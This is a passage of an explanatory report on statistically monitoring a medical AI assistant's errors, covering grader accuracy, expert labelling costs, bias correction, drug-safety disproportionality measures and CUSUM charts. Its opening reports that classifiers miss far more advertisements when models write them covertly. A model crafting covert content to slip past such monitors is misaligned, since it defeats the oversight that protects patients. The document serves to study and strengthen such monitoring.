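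MiniLM, a small classifier that works on pairs of sentences, missed 119 (6%) of the original advertisements. It missed 13% when newer models wrote the advertisements and nothing else changed, and 549 (29%) when those models also wrote covertly and appealed to emotion. It missed 37% of the covert advertisements that appealed to reason. The best classifier, a version of ModernBERT that labels individual words and word parts, found about 99% or more of the advertisements in every test set.

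A hospital that counted errors with a classifier like MiniLM could easily conclude that an update had improved its assistant when the classifier was only missing more errors. If the share of errors the classifier misses rises from 6% to 29%, it flags about a quarter fewer real errors, although the assistant makes as many as before.

Judging by its reported precision, the ModernBERT classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the answers without advertisements. At the prevalence in the dosing example, roughly half of its flags would be correct. But it was trained on more than 10,000 labelled advertisements, and a hospital would not have a training set like that for an error it has not yet discovered.

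### What expert labels cost

Training a classifier and measuring a grader's mistakes both require expert labels. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe the work involved in collecting these labels in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had GPT-4 write 450 clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations and recruited 50 doctors to check the notes. The doctors first took a short course and had to pass a questionnaire. Two doctors then compared every sentence of each note with the transcript and checked the transcript for anything important that the note left out. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

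Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, meaning a statement the transcript did not support. The doctors rated 84 of these as major because they could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is 0.65% of all sentences, close to the rate of excessive doses among the kidney patients.

The doctors received £5 per note. If each of the two received that fee, the 450 notes cost £4,500, plus the senior clinician's time. At that rate, having two doctors check 100,000 answers a month would cost £1 million a month, although a short answer about a dose may take less time to check than a whole note.

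Even with this effort, there were few errors to use in comparing two versions of the software. Asgari and colleagues report that new instructions reduced major hallucinations by 75%, but this was a drop from four to one in 25 notes. If both versions were equally prone to them, five hallucinations would split at least that unevenly by chance about 38% of the time. The fall in major omissions from 24 to 10 is better evidence. The researchers, all employees of the company whose note-writing software they were testing, call human annotation "expensive and unsustainable" and suggest using language models as graders, with clinicians checking a sample.

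### Correcting for known mistakes

If the tester knows how often the grader is wrong, simple algebra removes the bias. The flagged share p consists of real errors the grader has caught and sound answers it has wrongly flagged, so p = sπ + f(1 − π). Solving for the true rate gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as graders. The formula gives the true rate for both groups, which is (5.45% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 0.6% for the kidney patients and 0.15% / 75% = 0.2% for everyone else.

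The correction is right on average, but it can't recover the information lost to false flags. Even if the tester knew s and f exactly, the 95% interval for the kidney patients would be 0.6% plus or minus 0.84 percentage points. In about one month in twelve, the flagged share would fall below 5% by chance, making the estimated error rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the formula to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers make similar points, and sets negative estimates to zero.

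In practice, the tester has to estimate s and f from answers that experts have also graded. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance. In terms of the error rate, their formula is

Var = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of answers the machine graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and wrong answers in the experts' set. With 1,000 sound and 100 wrong answers, the interval for the kidney patients widens to about plus or minus 2.0 points. Nearly all of the increase comes from f, because π² is tiny. Lee and colleagues recommend dividing the expert labels unevenly to shorten the interval, which here means spending almost all of them on sound answers. But the tester still needs some known errors to estimate s, and finding 100 excessive doses by reading random answers would take about 45,000 of them. Writing the errors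 oneself is quicker, but they may be easier to catch than real ones.

Comparing two groups is easier if f is the same in both, because any mistake in the estimate of f then cancels out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison can go wrong if the grader's mistakes differ. Fiedler had language models grade two other models' answers to exam questions and measured each grader's quality by s − f, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect grading. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's, and a correction that used the same s and f for both models gave high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. The tester therefore needs separate expert labels for kidney patients and for everyone else, which removes much of the saving.

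The formula also doesn't help when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a batch in which the grader reported an error rate of 0%. Without human labels, that result sets no upper limit on the true rate. If experts have shown that the grader catches 80% of errors, the rule of three still applies, but the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n).

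All of this assumes that the experts grade correctly. A clinician who marked 0.5% of correct answers as wrong would add about 25 false errors to the 30 real ones among the kidney patients.

### Many machine labels and a few expert ones

Prediction-powered inference, a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoids the need to know s and f. Experts grade a random sample of the answers, and the machine grades both the sample and the rest. The estimate is

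π = y + λ(p_rest − p_sample)

where y is the share of errors the experts find, and the two p's are the machine's flagged shares. If the sample happens to contain more flagged answers than the rest, it probably also contains more errors than usual, so the formula lowers the experts' figure. The weight λ determines by how much. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased.

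The choice of λ matters a lot when errors are rare. With λ = 1 and the grader from the dosing example, the variance for the kidney patients would be about eight times that of the expert labels alone, because the false flags add noise. *PPI++* (2023) describes a way to choose λ from the data so that the result is essentially never worse than using only the experts. But it can't be much better here, because the flags correlate only weakly with the real errors. A thousand expert labels combined with the grader would give an estimate as precise as one from at most about 1,070 expert labels alone. If half of all answers contained an error, the limit for the same grader would be about 2,350.

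A small number of reliable labels can measure the rate of a rare error more precisely than a large number of poor ones. If experts graded 1,000 random answers about kidney patients, the interval would be about plus or minus 0.5 points. The machine's labels for all 5,000 answers give plus or minus 0.84 points, even with a perfect correction.

### Reading the flagged answers

The grader is more useful for choosing which answers the experts should read. Suppose they read all 273 flagged answers about kidney patients and a random 1,000 of the 4,893 other flags. They would confirm about 24 excessive doses in the first group and 31 in the second, which implies about 152 among all the other flags. The confirmed rates would then be 0.48% and 0.16%, so the threefold difference would be visible again and large enough to detect in most months. At £10 per answer, the price of two doctors in Asgari and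 colleagues' study, this would cost about £12,700 a month.

The experts should not know which answers the machine has flagged, because people tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen, as the NHS evaluation suggested. Mixing in some unflagged answers helps to hide which ones were flagged.

The experts also need to read unflagged answers to find out what the grader misses. In the dosing example, the 4,727 unflagged answers about kidney patients contain six excessive doses. A random sample of 500 would have a 51% chance of containing none of them. In that case, the upper limit from the rule of three would be an error rate of 0.6%, or 28 missed errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the experts would have to read about 1,860 (39%) of the unflagged answers.

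A grader that catches 80% of excessive doses on average may catch none of a particular kind. If the grader and the assistant learned the same wrong dosing rule from the same literature, the grader will approve every answer that follows it. Reviewing the flagged answers would never reveal the error, and reviewing a small random sample of the rest would probably miss it too.

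## Disproportionality analysis of answer logs

To use a paired test, a hospital must first suspect a particular error. A hospital with 100,000 answers a month often has no specific suspicion, because the fault could lie in any combination of a topic or patient group with a type of error. Disproportionality analysis searches all these combinations for those that occur more often than expected from the rest of the data. The method comes from drug safety, where regulators have the same problem with side effects.

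### Side effects without a denominator

Doctors and patients can report suspected harm from a medicine, and the reports are collected in large databases. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly 40 million reports from VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) points out that many side effects never reach such databases, which also contain little information on how many people took each drug. Fifty reports of liver damage could therefore come from a thousand users of a drug or from ten million.

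Regulators compare the side-effect reports about one drug with those about all others. If liver damage accounts for 5% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all others, it is reported disproportionately often for that drug. Drug-safety researchers call this a statistical signal. It gives experts a reason to read the reports but does not prove that the drug caused the harm. A popular drug gets more reports of every kind, so the number of users largely cancels out when regulators compare percentages.

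### Four measures from one table

All the common measures start from a table with two rows and two columns. For the dosing example, with perfect grading, it looks like this:

| | Excessive dose | No excessive dose | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Poor kidney function** | a = 30 | b = 4,970 | 5,000 |
| **All other answers** | c = 190 | d = 94,810 | 95,000 |

In a regulator's database, the top row would contain the reports about one drug and the left column the reports of one side effect.

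The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share in the top row by the share in the bottom row:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 0.6% / 0.2% = 3.0

The natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)), which is 0.196 here. The 95% interval for the ratio therefore runs from 2.0 to 4.4.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares. It is ad/bc, or 3.01, with an interval from 2.05 to 4.43. When errors are rare, the two ratios are almost the same because b is nearly equal to the row total.

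The information component (IC) compares the observed count with an expected one, E. Kidney patients account for 5% of all answers, so one would expect them to account for 5% of the 220 excessive doses, or 11. In the form that *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, uses, the measure is

IC = log₂[(a + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)] = log₂(30.5/11.5) = 1.41

An IC of 0 means the combination occurs as often as expected, and each additional unit means a doubling. The lower limit of the 95% interval is IC − 3.3/(a + 0.5)^0.5 − 2/(a + 0.5)^1.5, which is 0.80.

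Adding 0.5 to both the observed and expected counts pulls the estimate towards "no association", which statisticians call shrinkage. Tan and colleagues give the example of one report where 0.01 would be expected. The plain ratio is 100, but the single report may be a coincidence, and shrinkage lowers the ratio to 2.94. The ratio for the kidney patients falls only from 2.73 to 2.65, because it rests on 30 cases, which are much harder to explain by chance. A large database has thousands of combinations with tiny expected counts, and without shrinkage the chance findings among them would fill the top of the list.

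The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) also shrinks ratios based on small counts, but it derives the amount of shrinkage from the data. The method assumes that the true ratios of all combinations follow a mixture of two distributions, one for the majority near 1 and one for the few real signals. It fits this mixture to the whole database, then uses each combination's count to calculate a probability distribution for its true ratio. The EBGM is the geometric mean of that distribution. Because it depends on the rest of the database, the dosing example has no single EBGM. Under the simpler assumption in Tan and colleagues' illustration, it is about 2.6.

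Lin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, list the thresholds that many drug-safety studies use:

| Measure | Dosing example | Lower limit | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.0 | 2.0 | PRR of at least 2, χ² of at least 4, and at least 3 cases |
| ROR | 3.01 | 2.05 | Lower limit above 1 and at least 3 cases |
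| IC | 1.41 | 0.80 | Lower limit above 0 |
| EBGM | 2.6 | 1.9 | Lower limit above 2 |

The true ratio has a 95% probability of exceeding the lower limit of the EBGM. The dosing example, with χ² at about 35, easily passes the first three thresholds but narrowly fails the last, even though the true error rate has tripled.

Lin and colleagues accept a signal only if all four measures agree. The measures all use the same counts, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation, and in effect a signal only has to pass the strictest threshold. Candore, Juhlin and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases*, compared 15 algorithms based on five measures, using 220 products and seven databases. Performance depended strongly on the thresholds, while the choice of measure made no appreciable difference to the achievable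 performance. A hospital could therefore pick the measure its staff find easiest to understand and focus on setting the threshold.

### From drugs to topics

No published study appears to have applied these measures to a language model's answers, so using them on answer logs is a proposal. More broadly, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* already argues that people monitoring healthcare algorithms for harm can learn a lot from how regulators monitor drugs. It credits Embi with proposing the word "algorithmovigilance" for this monitoring in 2021.

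In an answer log, the topic or patient group replaces the drug, and the type of error or the recommended product replaces the side effect. An analyst first lists both, for example 400 topics and patient groups and 50 error types and products. Software then assigns every answer to its topics and groups, and a grader records any errors. The analyst counts the answers in each of the 20,000 combinations, calculates the expected count and one of the four measures for each, and sends the answers from combinations above the threshold to clinicians to read.

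The topic should come from the question and the patient's record, never from the answer, so that it stays separate from the error being counted. Fusaroli and colleagues describe a case in which drug safety reports listed the reason for a treatment as if it were a side effect. VigiBase contains 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema, a swelling disorder, with the drug lanadelumab, where 0.6 would be expected, because doctors prescribe lanadelumab only for that disorder. Similarly, if software filed every answer that mentions a very high dose under "overdose", that topic would have an extremely high ratio for excessive doses even if the assistant had made no errors.

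For the preference example, the analyst would count recommendations of drug A among the 2,000 answers about anticoagulants. If all 60 extra recommendations concern the 400 patients over 80, the assistant recommends drug A to 55% of them and to 40% of the others. The ROR is then 1.83 with a lower limit of 1.47, and the IC has a lower limit of 0.13, so both pass their thresholds. The PRR is only 1.4, and it would reach its threshold of 2 only if the assistant recommended drug A to at least 80% of the older patients. A threshold this high suits rare side effects but not a small shift in a common answer.

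An alarm is easier to follow up in an answer log than in a drug database. Montelukast, an asthma drug, has no more reports of sensitivity to light than expected (31 reported, 37 expected). Experts nevertheless recognised a signal in 2009 from only 16 cases, according to Fusaroli and colleagues. In four of these cases the sensitivity went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those four it returned when the patient started again. A tester can repeat such an experiment on a language model as often as necessary, as a paired test.

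### Knowing the number of answers

The greatest advantage of an answer log is that it also contains the answers without errors. Suppose the assistant usually makes some kind of error in 2% of its answers, and a tenth of these errors are excessive doses. Then a fault triples every kind of error for kidney patients. A hospital that kept only a list of errors, as regulators do, would find this:

| | Answers | All errors | Excessive doses | Share of errors | Share of answers |
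|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor kidney function | 5,000 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 0.6% |
| All other answers | 95,000 | 1,900 | 190 | 10% | 0.2% |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3.0 when calculated from all answers, but exactly 1 when calculated from the errors alone, which hides the fault. With all answers included, the PRR is an ordinary ratio of two error rates. Fusaroli and colleagues warn against reading the PRR in drug safety as a relative risk, because the reports don't reflect how often side effects really occur.

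A complete log also avoids the distortions that come from people deciding what to report. Up to 1998, VigiBase had received one report linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. In 1999, after a fraudulent and since retracted publication had claimed such a link, it received 42, when 0.4 were expected. Publicity would similarly inflate the error count at a hospital that relied on complaints from its doctors, but it can't change the error rate in a log that a grader has checked in full.

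These advantages depend on accurate grading. With the grader that wrongly flags 5% of sound answers, the ratio for the dosing example was only 1.06.

### When every topic has the same fault

Disproportionality analysis uses the other topics as its baseline, so it can't detect an error that affects all topics equally. If the rate of excessive doses rose to 0.6% for everyone, the log would contain 600 excessive doses instead of 200, and the ratio for kidney patients would be 1. The analysis would also miss the preference for drug A if the assistant favoured it for patients of every age, sex and insurance status. Finding such an error requires a baseline outside the log, such as an earlier version of the model or a guideline.

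A large error in one topic can also hide a new error in another. Suppose the assistant has a known problem with children's doses and recommends an excessive dose in 410 of 5,000 answers about children. The rate of excessive doses among answers not about kidney patients then rises from 0.2% to 0.62%, and the ratio for kidney patients drops from 3.0 to 0.97. Drug-safety researchers call this masking. Once the analyst removes the answers about children, the ratio returns to 3.0.

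Masking has delayed the detection of real signals. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. They account for 43% of the rhabdomyolysis reports in VigiBase, and those reports raised the expected count for every other drug. For the antidepressant venlafaxine, the database had 15 rhabdomyolysis reports in 2003 against 23 expected, and the association only became visible in 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports that combined statins with rhabdomyolysis, the 2003 figures changed to 14 reports against 6 expected, so the signal could have emerged seven years earlier.

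A hospital can guard against masking by excluding known errors before it looks for new ones. Masking is harder to prevent when many moderately faulty topics raise the baseline together, because no single topic stands out.

### Harder patients

A high ratio can also have another, possibly harmless, explanation. One is confounding, in which a third factor affects both variables in the table. Fusaroli and colleagues found 36 reports of growth retardation after polio vaccination, where 11 were expected. The third factor here was age, because the vaccine goes mainly to small children, who are also the patients in whom doctors notice poor growth. Among children between 28 days and two years old, there were 34 reports against 31 expected.

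The obvious third factor in an answer log is difficulty. Suppose the assistant recommends an excessive dose to 1.1% of patients who take ten or more drugs and to 0.1% of everyone else, whether or not they have kidney disease. If half of the kidney patients but only a tenth of the others take that many drugs, the rates are 0.6% and 0.2%, as in the dosing example. When kidney patients are compared with other patients separately among those who take ten or more drugs and those who take fewer, the ratio is 1 in both groups.

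In one respect, confounding matters less here than in drug safety, where it can make a safe medicine look harmful. The kidney patients receive three times as many excessive doses whatever the cause, and the hospital would want to know that. But if confounding explains the excess, the hospital would be wrong to look for the fault in how the assistant reads kidney values.

Confounding can also hide an error. Finasteride, a drug that mostly men take, has 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, which is not a significant excess. Among men alone, there are 47 reports against 1 expected. The full database was a poor baseline because it includes many women, who get breast cancer far more often. Whether finasteride causes the cancer is still uncertain, because studies of patient registries conflict. Similarly, an assistant's error rate for young, healthy patients could be low but still much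 higher than it should be for such easy cases.

Dividing the data too finely leaves subsets that are too small to analyse. Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains VigiBase, recommends at least 3,000 to 5,000 reports for analysing a general subset of a database. An answer log needs far larger subsets, because each of those reports concerns a suspected side effect, whereas 5,000 answers at the usual rate contain only ten excessive doses. Dividing the data can also create new errors. The cancer drug pembrolizumab is known to damage the heart, and VigiBase has 359 reports of heart failure with it against 152 expected. When Fusaroli and colleagues kept only serious reports, the excess disappeared (261 against 291). Patients on pembrolizumab are already frail, so more of their minor problems count as serious, which distorts the comparison. An analyst who counted only the errors that harmed a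 patient could distort the comparison for kidney patients in the same way.

Cases may also not be independent. The cancer drug docetaxel has 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. Nearly all list the same seven complaints, probably because they come from one lawsuit. Without those reports, 67 remain, against 97 expected. In an answer log, a doctor who asks about the same patient 15 times could produce 15 answers that recommend an excessive dose. The analyst should therefore also count patients, because repeated answers about one patient, like repeated answers to one vignette, provide less evidence than the same number of answers about different ones.

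### Searching 20,000 combinations

The usual thresholds for the ROR and the IC correspond roughly to a one-sided test at the 2.5% level. If an analyst applies such a test to 20,000 combinations and none contains a shift, the analyst can expect 500 false alarms. If 20 combinations contain a shift and the test finds 16 of them, only about 3% of the alarms are real.

There will probably be fewer false alarms than this, because most combinations are rare and shrinkage suppresses their signals. If a combination is expected 0.5 times a month, the IC passes its threshold only when there are at least four cases, which happens by chance in 0.18% of months. With 20,000 combinations this rare, there would be about 35 false alarms a month. But power is also low, so if the true rate of such a combination tripled, the analyst would miss the increase in 93% of months. Fusaroli and colleagues caution that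 shrinkage doesn't formally limit the share of false signals.

The simplest formal correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each combination then needs a p-value below 0.025/20,000, or 0.00000125. The dosing example just passes, because 30 or more of the 220 excessive doses would go to kidney patients by chance about seven times in ten million. It would fail with 29. Even with the tripled rate, the count would be 29 or lower in almost half of all months, and the analyst would miss the problem in those months.

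In 1995, Benjamini and Hochberg published a less strict procedure that limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false alarms among the reported combinations. For a limit of 10%, the analyst sorts the 20,000 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most its rank times 10%/20,000, and reports that combination and all those before it. The smallest p-value must be at most 0.000005 to pass on its own, but the tenth smallest only has to be at most 0.00005. If nine other shifts have smaller p-values, 26 excessive doses among kidney patients are enough, and the power rises from about 52% to 79%. The drug-safety study *Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer* uses this procedure together with the four usual thresholds.

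An easier check is to see which alarms recur in the next month's answers. Only about 12 of 500 false alarms would recur by chance, while a systematic error recurs by definition. The dosing example would pass the 2.5% threshold nearly every month. Repeating the analysis doesn't remove confounding by difficult patients, however, because they would affect the next month's results too.

### Errors spread over related drugs

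The analyst must also decide how broad the categories should be. Suppose the answers about kidney patients are spread evenly over 20 drugs. Each drug would then have 250 such answers, with an average of 1.5 excessive doses instead of 0.5. Checking each drug separately would give one or two correct alarms among the 35 false ones, although the 20 drugs together have 30 excessive doses against an expected 11.

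In drug safety, signals have been missed both because a term was too narrow and because it was too broad. For tisagenlecleucel, a cancer therapy that weakens the immune system, Fusaroli and colleagues found no signal under the term "respiratory tract infection" (3 reports against 2 expected). When they added related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis, there were 109 reports against 83 expected. For efalizumab, a psoriasis drug, the broad category of nerve damage showed no significant excess (23 reports against 16 expected). Two specific diseases within that category did show a signal, one with 10 reports against 2 expected and the other, Guillain-Barré syndrome, with 3 against 0.1.

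Tree-based scanning, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues introduced in 2003, tests all levels at once. The analyst arranges the categories as a tree, for example with "poor kidney function" as a branch and the 20 drugs as its twigs. For each branch and twig with more errors than expected, a program calculates the likelihood ratio

(a/E)^a × [(C − a)/(C − E)]^(C − a)

where C is the total number of errors. For the kidney branch, with a = 30, E = 11 and C = 220, the result is about 160,000. In other words, the observed counts are 160,000 times as likely if kidney patients have an error rate of their own as they are if everyone has the same rate.

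A large tree can produce a high ratio somewhere by chance, so this number means little on its own. To measure how high the ratio can get by chance, the program redistributes the 220 errors at random over all answers, perhaps 9,999 times, and records the highest ratio in the tree each time. A branch counts as a signal if its ratio exceeds this maximum in at least 95% of the simulations. The 5% false alarm rate then applies to the entire search, however many branches there are. Tan and colleagues describe related tests for drug reports that also simulate the distribution of the highest likelihood ratio.

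The method finds only errors that are concentrated within a branch of the tree. If the tree grouped the answers by drug and ignored kidney function, the 20 extra doses would again be spread across 20 drugs.

An error that depends on two details at once, such as poor kidney function and a second drug, requires a much larger search. The 400 topics and groups form 79,800 pairs, which make almost four million combinations with the 50 error types and products. The search can still find the error if the second drug is on the analyst's list and the errors are concentrated. If all 20 extra doses concern the only 20 kidney patients who take the second drug, the count for that combination is 20 against 0.04 expected, which would pass any correction for four million tests. Searching the log then takes much less work than testing combinations of two details one by one, which would require 116,000 pairs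 of questions. The evidence would be far weaker if 2,000 kidney patients took that drug and 24 of them received an excessive dose, against 4.4 expected.

### The record in drug safety

Evans, Waller and Davis introduced the PRR, with thresholds that are still common, in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (2001). They applied it to British reports on 15 newly marketed drugs and obtained 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the patients' underlying disease, and 17% required further evaluation. It is encouraging that most of the signals were real, but these were the new drugs with the most reports, and a list of mostly known side effects is of limited use for finding new problems.

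Later tests used positive controls (drugs known to cause a certain harm) and negative controls (drugs known not to). The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the method ranks a random positive control above a random negative one. Random ranking would score 0.5. *An MCEM Framework for Drug Safety Signal Detection and Combination* reports an average AUC of 0.68 for a standard version of the empirical Bayes method on US reports. The AUC was lowest for heart attacks, at 0.58, and highest for kidney failure, at 0.69. The framework's refinement raised the average to 0.72.

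The worst results come from *Evaluation of disproportionality safety signaling applied to healthcare databases*, which tested 48 versions of the method on four kinds of harm in five healthcare databases, using 165 positive and 234 negative controls. Most AUCs were between 0.35 and 0.6, so many versions were no better than guessing. A few reached about 0.7 for kidney failure in one database. The estimated risks for negative controls were very often wrong by a factor of two or more, and the confidence intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have.

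Which of these tests is more relevant to answer logs is debatable. Like healthcare databases, and unlike collections of side-effect reports, a log includes the cases in which nothing went wrong, so the worst result can't be dismissed. But an analyst of healthcare data has to guess whether a heart attack some weeks after a prescription was related to the drug. Answer logs don't have this source of error, because an excessive dose is part of the answer itself. Confounding affects both logs and healthcare data, and the factor of two is a useful warning. The interval from 2.0 to 4.4 in the dosing example allows only for chance, and a twofold bias could turn a true ratio of 1.5 into 3.0.

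Candore and colleagues found that every method became less precise over a product's lifetime, probably because experts find the real side effects early and a growing share of later signals is false. A medical assistant might not follow this pattern, since each update can introduce new faults.

### A search with decoys

JANUS is the published method closest to a disproportionality analysis of model answers. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested it on non-medical questions. It compares the error rate among questions with a certain property, such as a long text, with the rate among all others, using the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio.

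To find out which differences chance can produce, JANUS shuffles the labels that record which questions have a property. Each shuffle creates a decoy property that has the same number of questions as the real one but no connection with the errors. If 10% of the decoys exceed a threshold, one would expect about four of 40 real properties to exceed it by chance. JANUS chooses the lowest threshold at which this expected number is at most 10% of the number of real properties that exceed it. It then checks the selected properties on held-out questions, where the difference must be in the same direction and at least ten percentage points.

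Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions they had built to contain a known weakness. The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to find a code in a set of linked tables. It was wrong in 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and in 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five of them described the same problem with long chains. An answer log would produce similar duplicates. Many kidney patients are also old and take several drugs, so the same 30 excessive doses would appear under kidney disease, old age and use of several drugs.

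JANUS confirmed no patterns in two public collections of questions, but the samples were too small to conclude much about the model. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time, and it reached about 80% power only when the difference was 36 to 47 points. The decoys also had no advantage over standard tests. When Repantis and colleagues removed every real association from one collection's data, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of trials, compared with 1.4% for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with the same final check. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 reduced JANUS's rate to 3.7%.

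A hospital would have far more data than 160 questions, but it would have to change the settings. The shift in the dosing example is only 0.4 percentage points, so it could never meet a minimum of ten points, even with millions of answers. A minimum ratio, such as the PRR of 2 that Evans and colleagues chose, is better suited to errors this rare.

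## Monitoring answers over time

Because answers arrive every day, a hospital that counts errors once a month leaves a new fault in place longer than necessary. Testing more often could catch the fault sooner, but each extra test is another chance for a false alarm. Sequential tests are designed to allow frequent checks while limiting false alarms. The calculations below assume perfect grading. The dosing example also assumes that the usual rate is known to be 10 excessive doses a month in 5,000 answers about kidney patients.

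### Testing every week

Suppose the error rate never changes, and the hospital applies an ordinary test at the 5% level to each week's answers. The probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If the hospital instead tests all the answers it has collected so far every week, the probability is about 32%, because successive tests share most of their data, but it approaches 100% as testing continues. Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) similarly warn in *Shipman's statistical legacy* that even a doctor with ordinary death rates will eventually look unusual if tested often enough.

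The hospital could apply the Bonferroni correction and divide the 5% by the 52 weeks in a year. It would then raise the alarm at nine or more excessive doses in a week, compared with the usual 2.3. But a tripled rate produces nine or more in only 26% of weeks, so the average wait would be nearly four weeks. This method also ignores evidence from earlier weeks. Two consecutive weeks with eight excessive doses each would not raise an alarm, although together they are very unlikely to occur by chance.

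### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more efficient test during the Second World War, when inspectors wanted to test as few munitions as possible. The tester chooses two error rates to compare, here 0.2% and 0.6%, and updates a likelihood ratio after every answer. Each excessive dose multiplies the ratio by 3 because it is three times as likely at the higher rate, while each sound answer, which is slightly less likely at that rate, multiplies it by 0.994/0.998, or about 0.996.

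It is easier to add logarithms. Each excessive dose adds ln 3, or 1.10, to a score that starts at zero, and each sound answer subtracts 0.004. One excessive dose therefore outweighs about 270 sound answers. For a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, Wald's limits are

upper limit = ln[(1 − β)/α], lower limit = ln[β/(1 − α)]

For a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss, the upper limit is 4.50 and the lower limit is −2.29. The tester reports a shift if the score reaches the upper limit, concludes that the rate of excessive doses has not tripled if the score reaches the lower limit, and otherwise keeps testing. Four excessive doses in quick succession leave the score just below the upper limit, and a fifth triggers the alarm.

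At 30 excessive doses a month, the score rises by an average of 30 × ln 3 − 20, or 13.0, per month, so it takes about ten and a half days to reach the limit of 4.50. Overshoot, the amount by which the last jump takes the score past the limit, adds about one day. A conventional test with the same two error rates would always need about 3,000 answers, or 18 days.

The wait is much longer for smaller shifts, even if the tester sets the higher rate in the formula to exactly the right value:

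| Excessive doses a month | Average rise in the score per month | Average time to the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 30 (dosing example) | 13.0 | 10.5 days |
| From 10 to 20 | 3.9 | 35 days |
| From 10 to 15 | 1.1 | 4 months |
| From 10 to 12 | 0.19 | 24 months |

In the preference example, the same limits would detect the rise from 40% to 43% after about 37 days. All these figures depend on how accurate the grading is. With the error-prone grader described earlier, detecting the tripled rate would take about ten months instead of ten days.

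A test set to detect a large shift can also miss a small one altogether. If the tester is looking for 30 excessive doses a month and the true number is 12, the score falls by an average of 6.8 a month, and the tester will almost certainly conclude that nothing is wrong. The score rises on average only if there are more than 18 excessive doses a month.

### The cumulative sum chart

Wald's test ends with a decision, which suits a hospital that wants to check a new assistant once. If the assistant passes after a week and develops a fault in the seventh month, the test has already ended and can't detect the fault. Removing the lower limit would keep the test running, but the score would fall by about 9 points a month while the assistant worked normally. After six months it would be at −54, and a tripled rate would then take four and a half months to raise it to the alarm limit.

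The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, prevents this by setting the score back to zero whenever it would become negative. E. S. Page first described the method in 1954, according to *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, which applies it to newborn babies in poor condition. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgeons, gives the formula

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + mₜ)

where Xₜ is the score after case t and mₜ is what that case adds or subtracts. In the dosing example, a chart with the limit of 4.50 would detect the tripled rate about nine days after it began, however long the assistant had worked normally before.

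The disadvantage is that the chart will eventually raise a false alarm. Its users therefore specify the average time before a false alarm, called the in-control average run length, which is about 14 months for this chart. Raising the limit to 6.7 extends the run length to almost 11 years, while the average delay in detecting the tripled rate increases only from nine days to 14. The higher limit is probably worth the delay if a hospital monitors many topics. With 400 charts at the original limit, the hospital would have to investigate about 29 false alarms a month.

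Testers can also adjust the chart for the difficulty of each case. If p is the expected probability of an error for a patient and R is the increase in the odds that the tester wants to detect, an error adds ln[R/(1 − p + Rp)] to the score and a sound answer subtracts ln(1 − p + Rp). Suppose the assistant usually recommends an excessive dose to 1.1% of patients who take ten or more drugs and to 0.1% of others. With R = 3, an excessive dose adds about 1.1 in either group, but a sound answer subtracts 0.022 in the first group and only 0.002 in the second. If the expected probabilities are correct, an influx of patients who take many drugs therefore doesn't raise the score on average.

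### A shift of unknown size

A tester rarely knows in advance how large a shift will be. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022) note in *CGR-CUSUM* that most of the few existing charts for survival data require a guess at the size of the shift, and that a wrong guess can cause false alarms.

Martin Kulldorff and colleagues developed a maximized version of Wald's test for monitoring new vaccines in the records of US health plans. Instead of a fixed higher rate, it uses whichever rate fits the data best at the moment of testing. If c is the number of errors so far and μ the expected number, the score is

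c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)
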